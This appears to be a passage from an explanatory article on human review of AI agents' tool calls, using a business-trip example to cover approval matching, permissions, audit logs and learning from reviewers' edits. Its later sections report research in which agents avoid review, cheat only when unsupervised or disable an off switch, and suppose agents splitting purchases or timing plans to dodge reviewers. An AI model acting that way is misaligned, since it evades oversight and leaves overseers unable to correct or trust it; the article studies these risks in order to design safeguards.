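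Reviewers also need a way to explain their decisions. In LangChain's newer mode, a rejection can include a message to the model, but an edit can contain only the edited call. A developer who wants the agent to know the reason for an edit has to pass it on separately.

For the business trip, a fuller notice might read:

> The reviewer replaced the 10:00 flight with the 13:00 flight because it is cheaper. The 13:00 flight is booked. Do not propose the 10:00 flight again unless the reviewer asks for it. Check the taxi, lunch and email against the new arrival time, and submit any changes for approval. Tell the user that a reviewer changed the flight.

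Models don't always follow such notices. According to zhangzhefang-github, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes repeated the original call after an earlier version of the notice, and stronger wording stopped the repeats in tests with the Llama model. These were informal checks on models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would repeat the call. LangChain still advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a large one may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run a tool several times.

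Software can also enforce the most important part of the notice by storing the replaced call and refusing to run an identical one during the same task unless the reviewer explicitly allows it.

### Does approval of one action cover another?

The repeated email did not go out, because it needed a second approval. Users can easily lose that safeguard through the "approve and remember" option in Anthropic's toolkit, which saves a rule that lets matching calls skip the prompt. If such a rule had covered sending email, the original email would have gone out right after the edited version.

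A reviewer who types in the 13:00 flight and clicks "continue" has approved that flight. An approval no longer matches what runs if something changes afterwards, for example if the agent moves the taxi or a program rewrites a command the user has already accepted.

EU payment law has a strict rule for this situation. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 applies when a customer has to confirm an online payment with strong authentication, for example with a bank card's app and a fingerprint. The payment provider must do the following:

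- Show the payer the amount and the payee.
- Generate an authentication code that is specific to that amount and that payee.
- Accept the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Treat the code as invalid if either of them changes.

A code for paying an airline $250 therefore can't authorise a payment of $260 to the airline or $250 to a hotel. A lower price also voids the code, even though few customers would object to paying less.

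An agent can apply the same principle with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. If h(a′) is the fingerprint of the approved call, the software runs a call x only if

h(x) = h(a′)

The fingerprint needs to cover more than the amount and payee. Two flights can have the same price and airline but land three hours apart. The safest fingerprint includes the tool's name and all its arguments except fields that can't affect the outcome, such as an internal tracking number. Exact matching also makes it harder for an attacker to show a reviewer one action and run another.

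The payment rule also lets a payer approve several payments together, with a code specific to their total and payees. Approval of a whole plan could work similarly. The reviewer who accepted the $540 trip would have to approve it again at $470, and would then see the new flight next to the old taxi. But a total and a list of payees would not show that the agent had moved the taxi to 13:30 for the same fare, so approval should also cover the details of the plan's steps.

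The drawback is that the reviewer gets more prompts. The reviewer can avoid some of them by approving a range in advance, such as any taxi from the airport between 13:15 and 14:00 for up to $50. If A is the set of calls in this range, the software runs a call x only if x ∈ A. The agent can then repair the plan within limits that the reviewer has seen.

### Edits that exceed the reviewer's rights

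A person can approve the exact call an agent makes without having the authority to approve it. Suppose the agent can spend up to $1,000 per booking on a company card, but the human assistant who reviews its proposals may book only up to $300. The assistant changes the $180 hotel to a $500 suite. The payment succeeds because the bank checks the agent's access, not the assistant's.

Tallam discusses this as the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The proposed solution is to keep track of everyone who passed authority along to the agent, and to allow only what all of them may do. If K₁ to Kₙ are their sets of permissions, the agent's effective permissions are

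K\* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

with any expired permissions removed. If the assistant counts as a link in this chain, the $300 limit applies and the software blocks the suite. That seems right for edits, because the assistant chose the suite. A company might still let the assistant approve a $320 flight that the agent chose, but that should be a separate permission.

Under the formula, each new link can only reduce the permissions, so a manager who edits the assistant's request can't apply their own higher limit to it. The manager should instead submit the suite as a new request, which starts a new chain and makes clear whose authority the agent is using.

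LangChain lets developers decide, tool by tool, whether reviewers may approve, edit or reject a call. One of its examples lets reviewers approve or reject database commands but not edit them. These settings apply to tools, not to individual reviewers, so the application has to check who the reviewer is. The default mode also lets a reviewer switch a call to a different tool, so the software should apply the new tool's rules after a switch. Otherwise, a reviewer who may edit file writes but not database commands could turn a file write into a database command. These checks have to come before the edit notice, because the default notice describes every edit as authorised.

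### Approvals that go out of date

Anthropic notes that a request for approval can stay pending indefinitely, and that the program can shut down and resume when the reviewer's answer arrives. By then, the $250 fare may have risen to $390. The fare can also rise between the answer and the booking.

Cancelling every approval whenever anything changes would be safe but wasteful. To measure the waste, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, simulated 16 computing tasks, such as deleting files and changing access rights, and altered the data between an agent's decision and its action. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. For example, if an agent is about to publish a dataset that has passed its quality check, a new entry in the audit records is harmless, but the dataset then failing the quality check makes publishing it unsafe.

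They compared several checks, including these three:

| Question asked just before the action | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions for a safe action still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

All three checks stopped every unsafe action that the listed conditions covered. The third was much less disruptive, but it depended on someone listing the right conditions. When the researchers added five dangers that were not on the list, it stopped none of them.

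The check and the action also have to happen in a single operation. In one design, the software checked the data and then acted in a separate step. When a change came between the two steps, the results were as bad as with no check, with unsafe actions in 45.5% of all trials.

For the new flight, the conditions might be that the fare is at most $250 and the plane lands by 13:00. A change in the number of free seats would have no effect, but the booking would go back to the reviewer if the fare were $390. The airline's tool would have to accept an instruction such as "book this flight only if it costs $250 or less", because the price could rise between a separate check and the booking. An expiry time also helps guard against changes that the listed conditions don't cover, such as the client cancelling the meeting.

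The software should store these conditions itself. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, language models had to supply the version number of the record they had read. They sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record, and unsafe actions got through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe actions got through when the software kept the number.

Delays can also cause the software to ignore a reviewer's answer. LangChain lets developers write a rule that decides which calls need review, and it applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, the software disregards the answer and runs the original call. Suppose a company requires review of flights over $300, and the reviewer replaces a $320 flight with a $250 one. If the company raises the threshold to $350 before the agent resumes, and the rule looks up the current threshold, the agent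 books the $320 flight. LangChain therefore warns developers that the rule must always give the same result for the same call.

Each approval should work only once. LangChain warns that when a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools may run but still appear to be waiting. If the reviewer answers them again, they run twice. The EU regulation avoids the equivalent problem with payments by requiring providers to accept each authentication code only once.

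### What the log has to hold

The agent's conversation is a poor record of who decided what. In lesong36's log, the edited email appears as the agent's own work. With LangChain's current notice, the original call stays in the agent's message, and a developer who turns off the notice removes the explanation of why a different call ran. The JavaScript version labels the messages it creates after a rejection, but LangChain notes that it does not label a tool's output after an edit.

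A separate log should therefore contain at least the following:

| Entry | Example from the trip |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent proposed the $320 flight landing at 10:00 |
| Edit | The $250 flight landing at 13:00 replaced it |
| Editor | The traveller's assistant, with a booking limit of $300 |
| Reason | Lower price |
| Executed action | The exact call, when it ran and what the airline returned |
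| Later repairs | The agent moved the taxi to 13:30 because of this edit, and the assistant approved the move |

The log should include the proposal, because without it nobody could tell whether the agent or the assistant chose the late flight. It should also include the later repairs, or the assistant would appear to have picked the new taxi time. If the reviewer gives no reason, the log should show an empty reason field, since a reason the agent guessed would look like the reviewer's own words.

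The editor may also be a program. Anthropic lets developers install hooks, small programs that run at set points in the agent's work, and one kind can approve a call and change its input without asking anyone. A log that shows only "approved with changes" would not show whether a person or a program made the edit. Hooks also receive identifiers for the session, the user's request and the tool call, which a developer can use to link an edit to the repairs that followed. Hooks are a better source for the log than the saved conversation, which may lag behind events.

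Tallam's architecture hides a change from the agent but records it for auditors. Each record is a set of six items:

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

Π is the chain of people and agents whose authority the action relied on. D(a) is the decision, including whether someone modified the action, and C lists the rules behind it. R shows whether each part of the system carried out the decision. χ links the record to related ones, and μ is a digital signature that reveals later tampering. The records also form a chain, so an auditor can detect a deletion. Nobody may alter a finished record, and a correction has to be a new record that refers to the old one. The format has no separate item for a reviewer's reason, so an operator who adopts it would need to add one.

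Tallam also requires that auditors be able to tell a missing record from an action that never happened. For edits, this means logging even the approvals that make no changes. Otherwise, when a proposal has no recorded edit, auditors couldn't tell whether the reviewer accepted it unchanged or the software lost the edit.

The order of the entries matters too. If the software records the approved call before running it and adds the result afterwards, a crash in between leaves a record of an approved booking with no known outcome. That record indicates that the agent has to check with the airline before trying again.

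A complete log will contain private emails, travel plans and perhaps card numbers. Tallam's design lets software remove sensitive details before signing a record. An operator could also keep an email's text in a more restricted store and put only its fingerprint in the log. An auditor with access to the email could then confirm that it was the version the reviewer approved, while other readers of the log would see only that someone had edited it.

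## What an agent learns from being edited

A log of edits is also training data. If reviewers keep replacing early flights with cheaper ones, an operator can use the log to train the agent to propose cheaper flights itself. However, the agent may misjudge why reviewers made their edits. It may also learn to get fewer edits without improving its plans, for example by booking through a tool that nobody reviews.

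### An edit as a noisy choice

To apply Bayes' rule to an edit, the agent needs to know how likely people with different wishes are to make it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a formula. They treat many kinds of feedback to a robot, from pushing its arm to switching it off, as a choice from a set of options C. If r(c) is how much the person values the result of option c, the probability of choosing c\* is

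P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β · r(c\*)) / Σ exp(β · r(c))

where the sum covers every option in C. The number β measures how reliably people choose what they value most. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose that β = 1 and that the reviewer of the business trip was choosing between the $320 flight landing at 10:00 and the $250 flight landing at 13:00. A price-minded reviewer loses one unit of value for every $100 of fare, so the later flight is worth 0.7 more. A time-minded reviewer loses one unit for every hour after 10:00, so it is worth 3 less. The probabilities of choosing the later flight are

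price-minded: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)) = 0.67

time-minded: 1 / (1 + exp(3)) = 0.05

If the agent considered both types equally likely before the edit, it should now be 93% confident that the reviewer is price-minded.

That is a lot of confidence to get from one edit, and it depends on there being only two possible explanations. The reviewer might have had a reason that will never come up again, such as a dentist's appointment that morning. An agent that doesn't know about the appointment can do no better than treat the choice as a coin toss. Adding this explanation changes the result considerably:

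| Explanation | Probability before the edit | Probability of making the edit | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | 33% | 0.67 | 55% |
| Time-minded | 33% | 0.05 | 4% |
| One-off reason | 33% | 0.50 | 41% |

More edits help, but slowly. If the reviewer makes the same $70 saving on every trip, the agent needs 11 edits to be 95% sure that the reviewer cares about price, rather than having a new hidden reason each time. For a more consistent reviewer, with β = 3, the agent needs six. Asking "Did you choose this flight for its price?" would usually be quicker.

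### What the reviewer was choosing between

The agent also has to work out what result the reviewer expected. Jeon and colleagues handle this with a grounding function, which translates each option into the robot's resulting behaviour. For example, pushing a robot's arm directly changes only one point on the arm's path. The grounding function bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit, and the robot learns from the whole new path.

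The equivalent for a plan is what happens to the steps the reviewer didn't touch. Suppose one price-minded reviewer values the client lunch at 5 units and another doesn't care about it. If the agent assumes that the reviewer wanted only the flight changed, it takes the edit as accepting a missed lunch. The reviewer who values the lunch would make that edit with a probability of only 0.01, so the agent becomes 98% confident that the lunch doesn't matter to the reviewer. If the agent instead assumes that the reviewer expected the taxi and lunch to move, both reviewers are equally likely to make the edit, and the agent learns nothing from it about whether the lunch matters.

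An agent therefore has to know what an edit means for the current plan before it can safely learn from the edit. If it guesses wrong, it may start choosing cheap fares even when that means missing client meetings.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson if it misjudges which options the reviewer considered. Suppose it assumes that the reviewer saw the $270 flight landing at 10:15 and rejected it. It might then infer that the reviewer dislikes stops or wants to arrive in the afternoon. But the reviewer may never have seen that flight. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent can get such an unstated set of options wrong. A more cautious approach, which they call "improvement", compares only the robot's original behaviour with the person's improved version. Here, the agent would learn only that the reviewer preferred the edited plan to the original.

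They also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses. Editing a plan instead of rejecting it suggests that the reviewer thought the rest was worth keeping. This is weak evidence about the hotel, though, because the reviewer may not have looked at it.

### Assuming only that the edit is an improvement

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed a method that needs no formula for how people choose. In coactive learning, the program proposes something, the user returns a better version, and the program learns from the difference. The user's version doesn't have to be the best possible one. This suits trip planning, since few reviewers search every flight before making a change.

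Their basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each option by a list of numbers φ and gives each number a weight in w. It proposes the option with the highest total, w · φ. If the user replaces option y with ȳ, it updates the weights:

w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

Suppose the travel agent describes flights by their fare in hundreds of dollars and their landing time in hours after 10:00. The edit replaces (3.2, 0) with (2.5, 3). The agent's weights, which started at zero, are now −0.7 for the fare and 3 for the landing time. It has correctly learned that the reviewer dislikes high fares, but it has also inferred that the reviewer likes landing late, when the later landing may just be a side effect of choosing the cheaper flight.

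Next month's options are a $230 flight landing at 08:00 and a $310 flight landing at 13:00. The agent proposes the $310 flight. If the reviewer switches to the $230 one, the weights on price and landing time become −1.5 and −2. Both edits lower the weight on price, and the second removes the mistaken preference for late landings. But the agent now prefers early landings, so it would propose the 10:00 flight again if the original choice came up.

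Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that such errors shrink on average. Let U be the user's true valuation and y\* the best option. They assume that each edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best option, apart from an error ξ:

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α[U(y\*) − U(y)] − ξ

After T rounds, the average gap between the proposals and the best options is then at most

(1/αT) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

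where R is the greatest possible length of φ and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weights. The second term halves when the number of rounds quadruples, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The first term doesn't shrink if the user keeps making mistakes. For an agent that books one trip a month, getting from the bound for one year to half that bound would take three more years.

To check that people do make improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who answered questions with Google. They put the results each student had clicked at the top of the list. Human assessors rated the new list better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining lists had not changed.

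Edits to plans might do worse on this test. A plan with a 13:00 flight and a 10:30 taxi is probably worse than the original, even if the reviewer prefers the new flight. Training on the repaired plan the reviewer finally accepted would be safer.

An agent also can't learn a preference about something it doesn't record. If the reviewer chose the flight for its airline, an agent that tracks only fares and landing times will try to explain the choice by those. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) extends the method by letting users add a critique to their improvement, so that the program can learn about features it lacked. A reviewer's short explanation, such as "I have a voucher for this airline", could likewise help a travel-booking agent learn about a feature it doesn't track.

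### Training writing assistants on edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, applied the idea to language models. In their framework, PRELUDE, the agent tries to infer a preference in words, such as "bullet points, brief", from the user's past edits. Their program for doing so, CIPHER, worked like this in its main version:

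1. Find the five past tasks most similar to the new one.
2. Merge the preferences stored with those tasks into a single description.
3. Write a draft to fit that description.
4. If the user changes the draft by more than a small amount, ask the model what preference would explain the edit, and store the answer with the task.

The "user" was GPT-4, with hidden preferences that depended on the source of the document. For example, it wanted news articles rewritten for young children and Wikipedia pages turned into notes. The agent, also based on GPT-4, was never told the source. Gao and colleagues ran 200 rounds of summarising and 200 of writing emails, and counted the tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced:

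| Method | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all tasks, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning a single preference for all summaries was worse than learning nothing, probably because the agent applied one kind of document's style to the others.

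Gao and colleagues also ran small tests with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival method's in 73.3% of pairs. Three other people edited outputs to fit a given preference, and they made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's outputs as to those of an agent that knew the preference.

More recent work trains the model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit can serve as three kinds of training data. If a user changes response y to y′ in context x, a developer can train the model to

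- **copy the edited version**, by raising the probability of y′ given x;
- **prefer the edited version**, by raising the probability of y′ relative to that of y;
- **reduce the cost**, by predicting how much users will change each response and favouring responses that need few changes.

Which method works best provably depends on the users and the data. Training the model to copy the edited version, y′, works well if users usually turn the draft, y, into something close to ideal. If they fix only part of it, the model learns to reproduce their unfinished work. Learning a preference for y′ over y is less sensitive to partial edits, because y′ can be better than y and still have faults.

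To test this, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 to 20,000 simulated edits per task. "Thorough" users corrected everything they disliked, while "partial" users corrected only some of it. The trained model then wrote for thorough users. The figures show how much those users changed, relative to the length of the response:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
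|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copy and prefer together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, copying worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones, as the theory predicts. Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost method because it was hard to implement.

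A reviewer who moves the flight in a travel plan to a later time but leaves the taxi booking unchanged has made a partial edit. An agent trained to copy the edited plan could learn to book taxis that leave before the plane lands.

Counting changed words also works better for prose than for plans, where changing only a flight number can have large consequences. The measured size of an edit to a plan should depend on those consequences.

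### When the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't

Misra and colleagues assume that people edit a response because it is deficient, but people may also need to change a response that was as good as the available information allowed.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters in which a clinician edited a clinical note drafted by an AI product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, one that nothing in the AI's input supported. For example, a clinician might have added a recent test result or something the patient said in the corridor. The percentage counts notes, so the share of individual edits that were ungrounded could be much lower.

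Training on such edits can teach a model to make things up. Since the real notes were confidential, Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to AI-written hospital summaries, using clinicians' summaries as a guide. They then trained three small models on the edited versions. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, the models' scores fell from 3.39 to 1.94, from 2.92 to 1.95, and from 2.32 to 2.14.

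Undoing the ungrounded edits before training largely prevented this. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the original model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on the filtered edits produced a summary at least as well grounded as the original model's in nine.

The same thing could happen with the business trip. Suppose the reviewer phones the client, agrees on lunch at 14:30 and changes the time in the plan. The agent has no record of the call. If it trains on many edits like this, it may start moving lunches to times that no client has accepted. A filter would exclude the edit from training because nothing in the agent's input supports the new time.

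However, filters make mistakes. Jeong and colleagues used a language model as their filter. For one of the three models' summaries, it agreed with clinicians in 117 of 150 cases about whether an edit was grounded. It did much worse at separating general improvements from personal preferences, agreeing with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those edits. This is another reason not to turn one person's edits into a policy for everybody.

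Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, used real conversations with chatbots to test whether language models could predict the changes users would ask for, and found that some requests were inherently hard to predict. Showing suggestions only when they were likely to be right raised their success rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. A set of five suggestions counted as successful if at least one was correct. An agent could similarly ask a reviewer "Would you prefer a cheaper flight?" only when it has good evidence that the reviewer would.

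### When the action that runs isn't the one the agent chose

Agents can also learn through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. An agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability that it chooses action a in state s. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the chosen action is always the one that runs, which is not true when a reviewer edits it.

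Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the model to cover such cases. Their modified-action Markov decision process has six parts:

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

S and A are the sets of possible states and actions, P_S gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The new term, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. Without edits, it equals π(a | s). If a reviewer replaces every flight over $300 with the cheapest one, the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests how the agent behaves in other states before deciding whether to intervene.

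How an agent responds to edits depends on what its learning algorithm tries to achieve. One common approach, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action with an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. P_A appears nowhere in this equation. The algorithm learns from the actions that ran, then plans as if it could always take the best one. Langlois and Everitt proved results for four objectives:

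| What the algorithm aims for | Example | Response to edits | Reason to avoid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total reward | Evolution strategies | Adapts to them fully | Yes, by avoiding states where edits happen or by changing what it proposes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Acts as if they did not exist | No |
| Correct values for the policy as chosen | Virtual Sarsa | Acts as if they did not exist | No |
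| Correct values for the policy as executed | Empirical Sarsa | Expects them later, but ignores them for the current action | Yes, by avoiding states where edits happen |

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that a travel agent earns a reward of 5 for a flight landing at 10:00, 3 for one landing at 11:00 and 2 for one landing at 13:00. It can use a booking tool with human review, where the reviewer changes every 10:00 flight to the 13:00 one and leaves the others alone. Or it can use a tool without review, which offers only a package worth 2.5. If the agent already knows what each booking is worth once it runs, the algorithms behave as follows:

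| Algorithm | Tool chosen | Flight it would propose for review | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | With review | 10:00 | 2 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Without review | 10:00 | 2.5 |
| Evolution strategies | With review | 11:00 | 3 |

The Q-learning agent proposes the 10:00 flight every time, however often the reviewer changes it. The empirical Sarsa agent learns to expect the change and avoids the reviewer by using the tool without review. The agent that maximises reward proposes a flight that the reviewer accepts, which seems to be the best behaviour of the three. But if the package were worth 4 instead of 2.5, this agent would also switch to the tool without review, while the Q-learning agent would still submit its 10:00 flight.

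Langlois and Everitt confirmed the pattern in a simple simulation. An agent could do a task for real or in a practice version, and in both it could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earned one point more. Whenever the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first tested its policy in the practice version. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor cancelled the real action and the agent received a reward of −3.

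Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm behaved the same way in every run. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat and got caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the practice version, where it could cheat unsupervised. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the practice version but cheat in the real task, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably the best of the three kinds, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious.

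Ignoring modifications can be unsafe. In two other tests, Q-learning left its off switch alone, as a supervisor would want, but it also drank whisky that made its later actions partly random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

The proof for Q-learning also requires that every action run infinitely often in every state. If a reviewer always replaces the 10:00 flight, that action never runs, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the agent never learns what the flight is worth.

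### Experiments with language-model agents

Developers often train language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, proved that DPO and a related method, IPO, have the same limitation as Q-learning, in that the resulting policy is optimal only if nobody modifies its actions.

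They then trained models to help groups with a logic puzzle. Each group saw four cards and had to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The group members were also language models, and in one condition their instructions were to acknowledge the trained model's suggestions but not act on them.

The share of completely correct answers rose in this condition for DPO, from 41.8% to 42.8%, and for IPO, from 35.2% to 39.1%, but a score that gave credit for partly correct answers fell for all six training methods. A method that trains the model to recognise disagreements within the group did best in both conditions, with 48.5% and 52.6% of answers completely correct. So the theory rules out a guarantee of good performance, but it doesn't predict how badly a particular model will do.

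Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, studied agents that receive suggestions. They argue that standard training doesn't teach an agent to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their training method penalizes the difference between the agent's response to a suggestion and what it would have done if told that the suggestion wouldn't help. The agent therefore changes its mind only when the improvement in the result outweighs the penalty. On average, groups with these agents reached more agreement on the task.

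Learning to resist poor advice is useful when an agent's partner may be wrong, but it could cause trouble with a reviewer, whose authorised edits are instructions rather than advice. The agent might resist a change of flight, for example, because it can't see the purpose. Training data should therefore distinguish advice from edits.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent can ask before acting. Two versions of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learn together on simulated multi-step tool-use tasks. At each step, one chooses whether to act or ask, while the other, playing the human, chooses whether to trust or oversee. In one task, the user's instruction leaves unclear who belongs on a guest list and how long access should last, so the agent may need to ask. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

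None of these experiments measures whether an agent starts avoiding review after people repeatedly edit its tool calls. Langlois and Everitt's results give a reason to expect this under some training methods, but their agents were far simpler than language models. A language model can also read an edit notice and change its next proposal, regardless of its training objective.

### Learning from edits without learning to avoid them

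An agent that ignores edits has no reason to avoid them, but it also learns nothing from them about what the reviewer wants. It would propose the 10:00 flight every month, and the reviewer would have to keep changing it. An agent that adapts to edits might spare the reviewer this work, or it might find a way to evade the reviewer's edits.

The operator could get some of both benefits by separating the two kinds of learning. It could use edits to update a model of what the reviewer values, then train the agent on that model as if the agent's chosen actions always ran. The edits would change the agent's goal without counting as obstacles to reaching it. After enough edits favouring cheap flights, the agent would propose cheap flights because they now earn a higher reward.

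What an agent learns from an edit depends on which action the training data contain. Suppose the agent proposes the 10:00 flight, the reviewer changes it to the 13:00 one, and the traveler arrives late. If the data pair the late arrival with the 13:00 flight, Q-learning learns only the value of that flight. If they pair it with the agent's proposal, the reviewer becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns that reviewed proposals lead to late arrivals. Langlois and Everitt note that pairing outcomes with proposals can make Q-learning account for interventions it would otherwise ignore. Training on outcomes should therefore use the executed action, although the log also contains the proposal.

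Even when the two kinds of learning are separated, an agent that plans far enough ahead might try to influence the edits if they can change its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews theoretical work that finds agents can have an incentive to interfere with the people who set their goals. According to that work, one safeguard is for the agent to judge possible futures by its current goal, so that it gains nothing by steering the reviewer towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

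Penalizing the agent for each edit is simpler but riskier. Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues both gave their agents the goal of reducing the total amount of editing. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, which can do little to reduce edits except write better drafts. But an agent with tools could also split a $600 purchase into smaller ones that don't need review, or submit its plans late in the day, when a tired reviewer approves everything. Both tactics would count as improvements because they reduce editing, even if the plans were no better.

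If an operator does use the number of edits as a measure of quality, software outside the agent's control should decide which actions people review. People should also review a random sample of the remaining actions. If edits become rarer but reviewers find as many faults in the sample as before, the agent hasn't learned to plan better trips.

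## How much of the outcome is the reviewer's doing

Suppose the agent books the 13:00 flight and leaves the rest of the trip unchanged, so the client waits alone at the 12:30 lunch. The log records that the reviewer changed the flight and that no software rechecked the taxi or the lunch afterwards. To decide how much of the missed lunch was the reviewer's doing, it helps to ask separately who caused it, who could have prevented it and who deserves blame.

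The answers can differ. The airline helped cause the missed lunch by selling the ticket, but it had no reason to refuse the sale and deserves no blame. The operator could have prevented it by switching on a check of edited plans, even though none of its staff handled this trip. The reviewer caused it and could have prevented it, but may deserve little blame if the taxi never appeared on the screen.

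A job description doesn't determine how much of the outcome is the reviewer's doing either. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility, the duties of a person's job, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the result. A reviewer who must make sure all bookings are correct has a large role responsibility, but can contribute little to the result if the software shows one booking at a time and allows ten seconds for each.

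### Would the lunch have gone ahead otherwise?

Most definitions of causation are all-or-nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead give each cause a score. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things stand or after a change to some other facts. Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the event alone decided the outcome. An event that isn't a cause scores 0.

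Their main example is an election between two candidates. If the winner gets six votes out of 11, each of the six voters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one voter mattered:

| Result | Other votes that must change (k) | Responsibility of each voter for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
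| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

To apply the score to the missed lunch, let E = 1 if the reviewer switches to the 13:00 flight, and R = 1 if the software rechecks the plan after an edit. Assume that the client was also free at 14:30. The lunch is missed only if E = 1 and R = 0. It would have taken place at 12:30 if the reviewer had kept the old flight, or at 14:30 if the software had rechecked the plan. Either change would have been enough, so k = 0 for both, and the edit and the missing recheck each score 1.

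The scores add up to 2, so they can't be shares of the blame. Another missing safeguard, such as a developer's warning that would have made the reviewer stop, would also score 1. Pointing to the missing recheck doesn't lower the reviewer's score, or vice versa.

A score falls only when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the agent had also sent the client to the wrong restaurant. The lunch would then have failed even with the old flight, so the edit and the agent's mistake each score 1/2. The reviewer's score has halved, although the reviewer was no more careful than before. The score measures how decisive an event was, not how badly anyone behaved.

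The degree of responsibility also depends on how an investigator models the events. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. In a model that records only the throws, Suzy's throw scores 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit, it scores 1, because the investigator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. If the investigator rules this out as unrealistic because Billy never misses, the score returns to 1/2.

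An incident report on the trip has the same weakness. A developer who leaves the missing recheck out of the model will conclude that the human's edit was the one decisive error. The list of possible causes should therefore come from someone whose own work could not be on it.

Some evidence suggests that the score matches how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)* describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group, including players in a triangle-counting game. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgements better than a model based only on whether one player's action had made the difference, and better than one based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

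### What the reviewer knew

A reviewer who had no idea that the taxi would stay at 10:30 has the same degree of responsibility as one who saw the problem and ignored it. To tell them apart, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable the person thought each one was:

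blame = Σ Pr(s) · responsibility in situation s

They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

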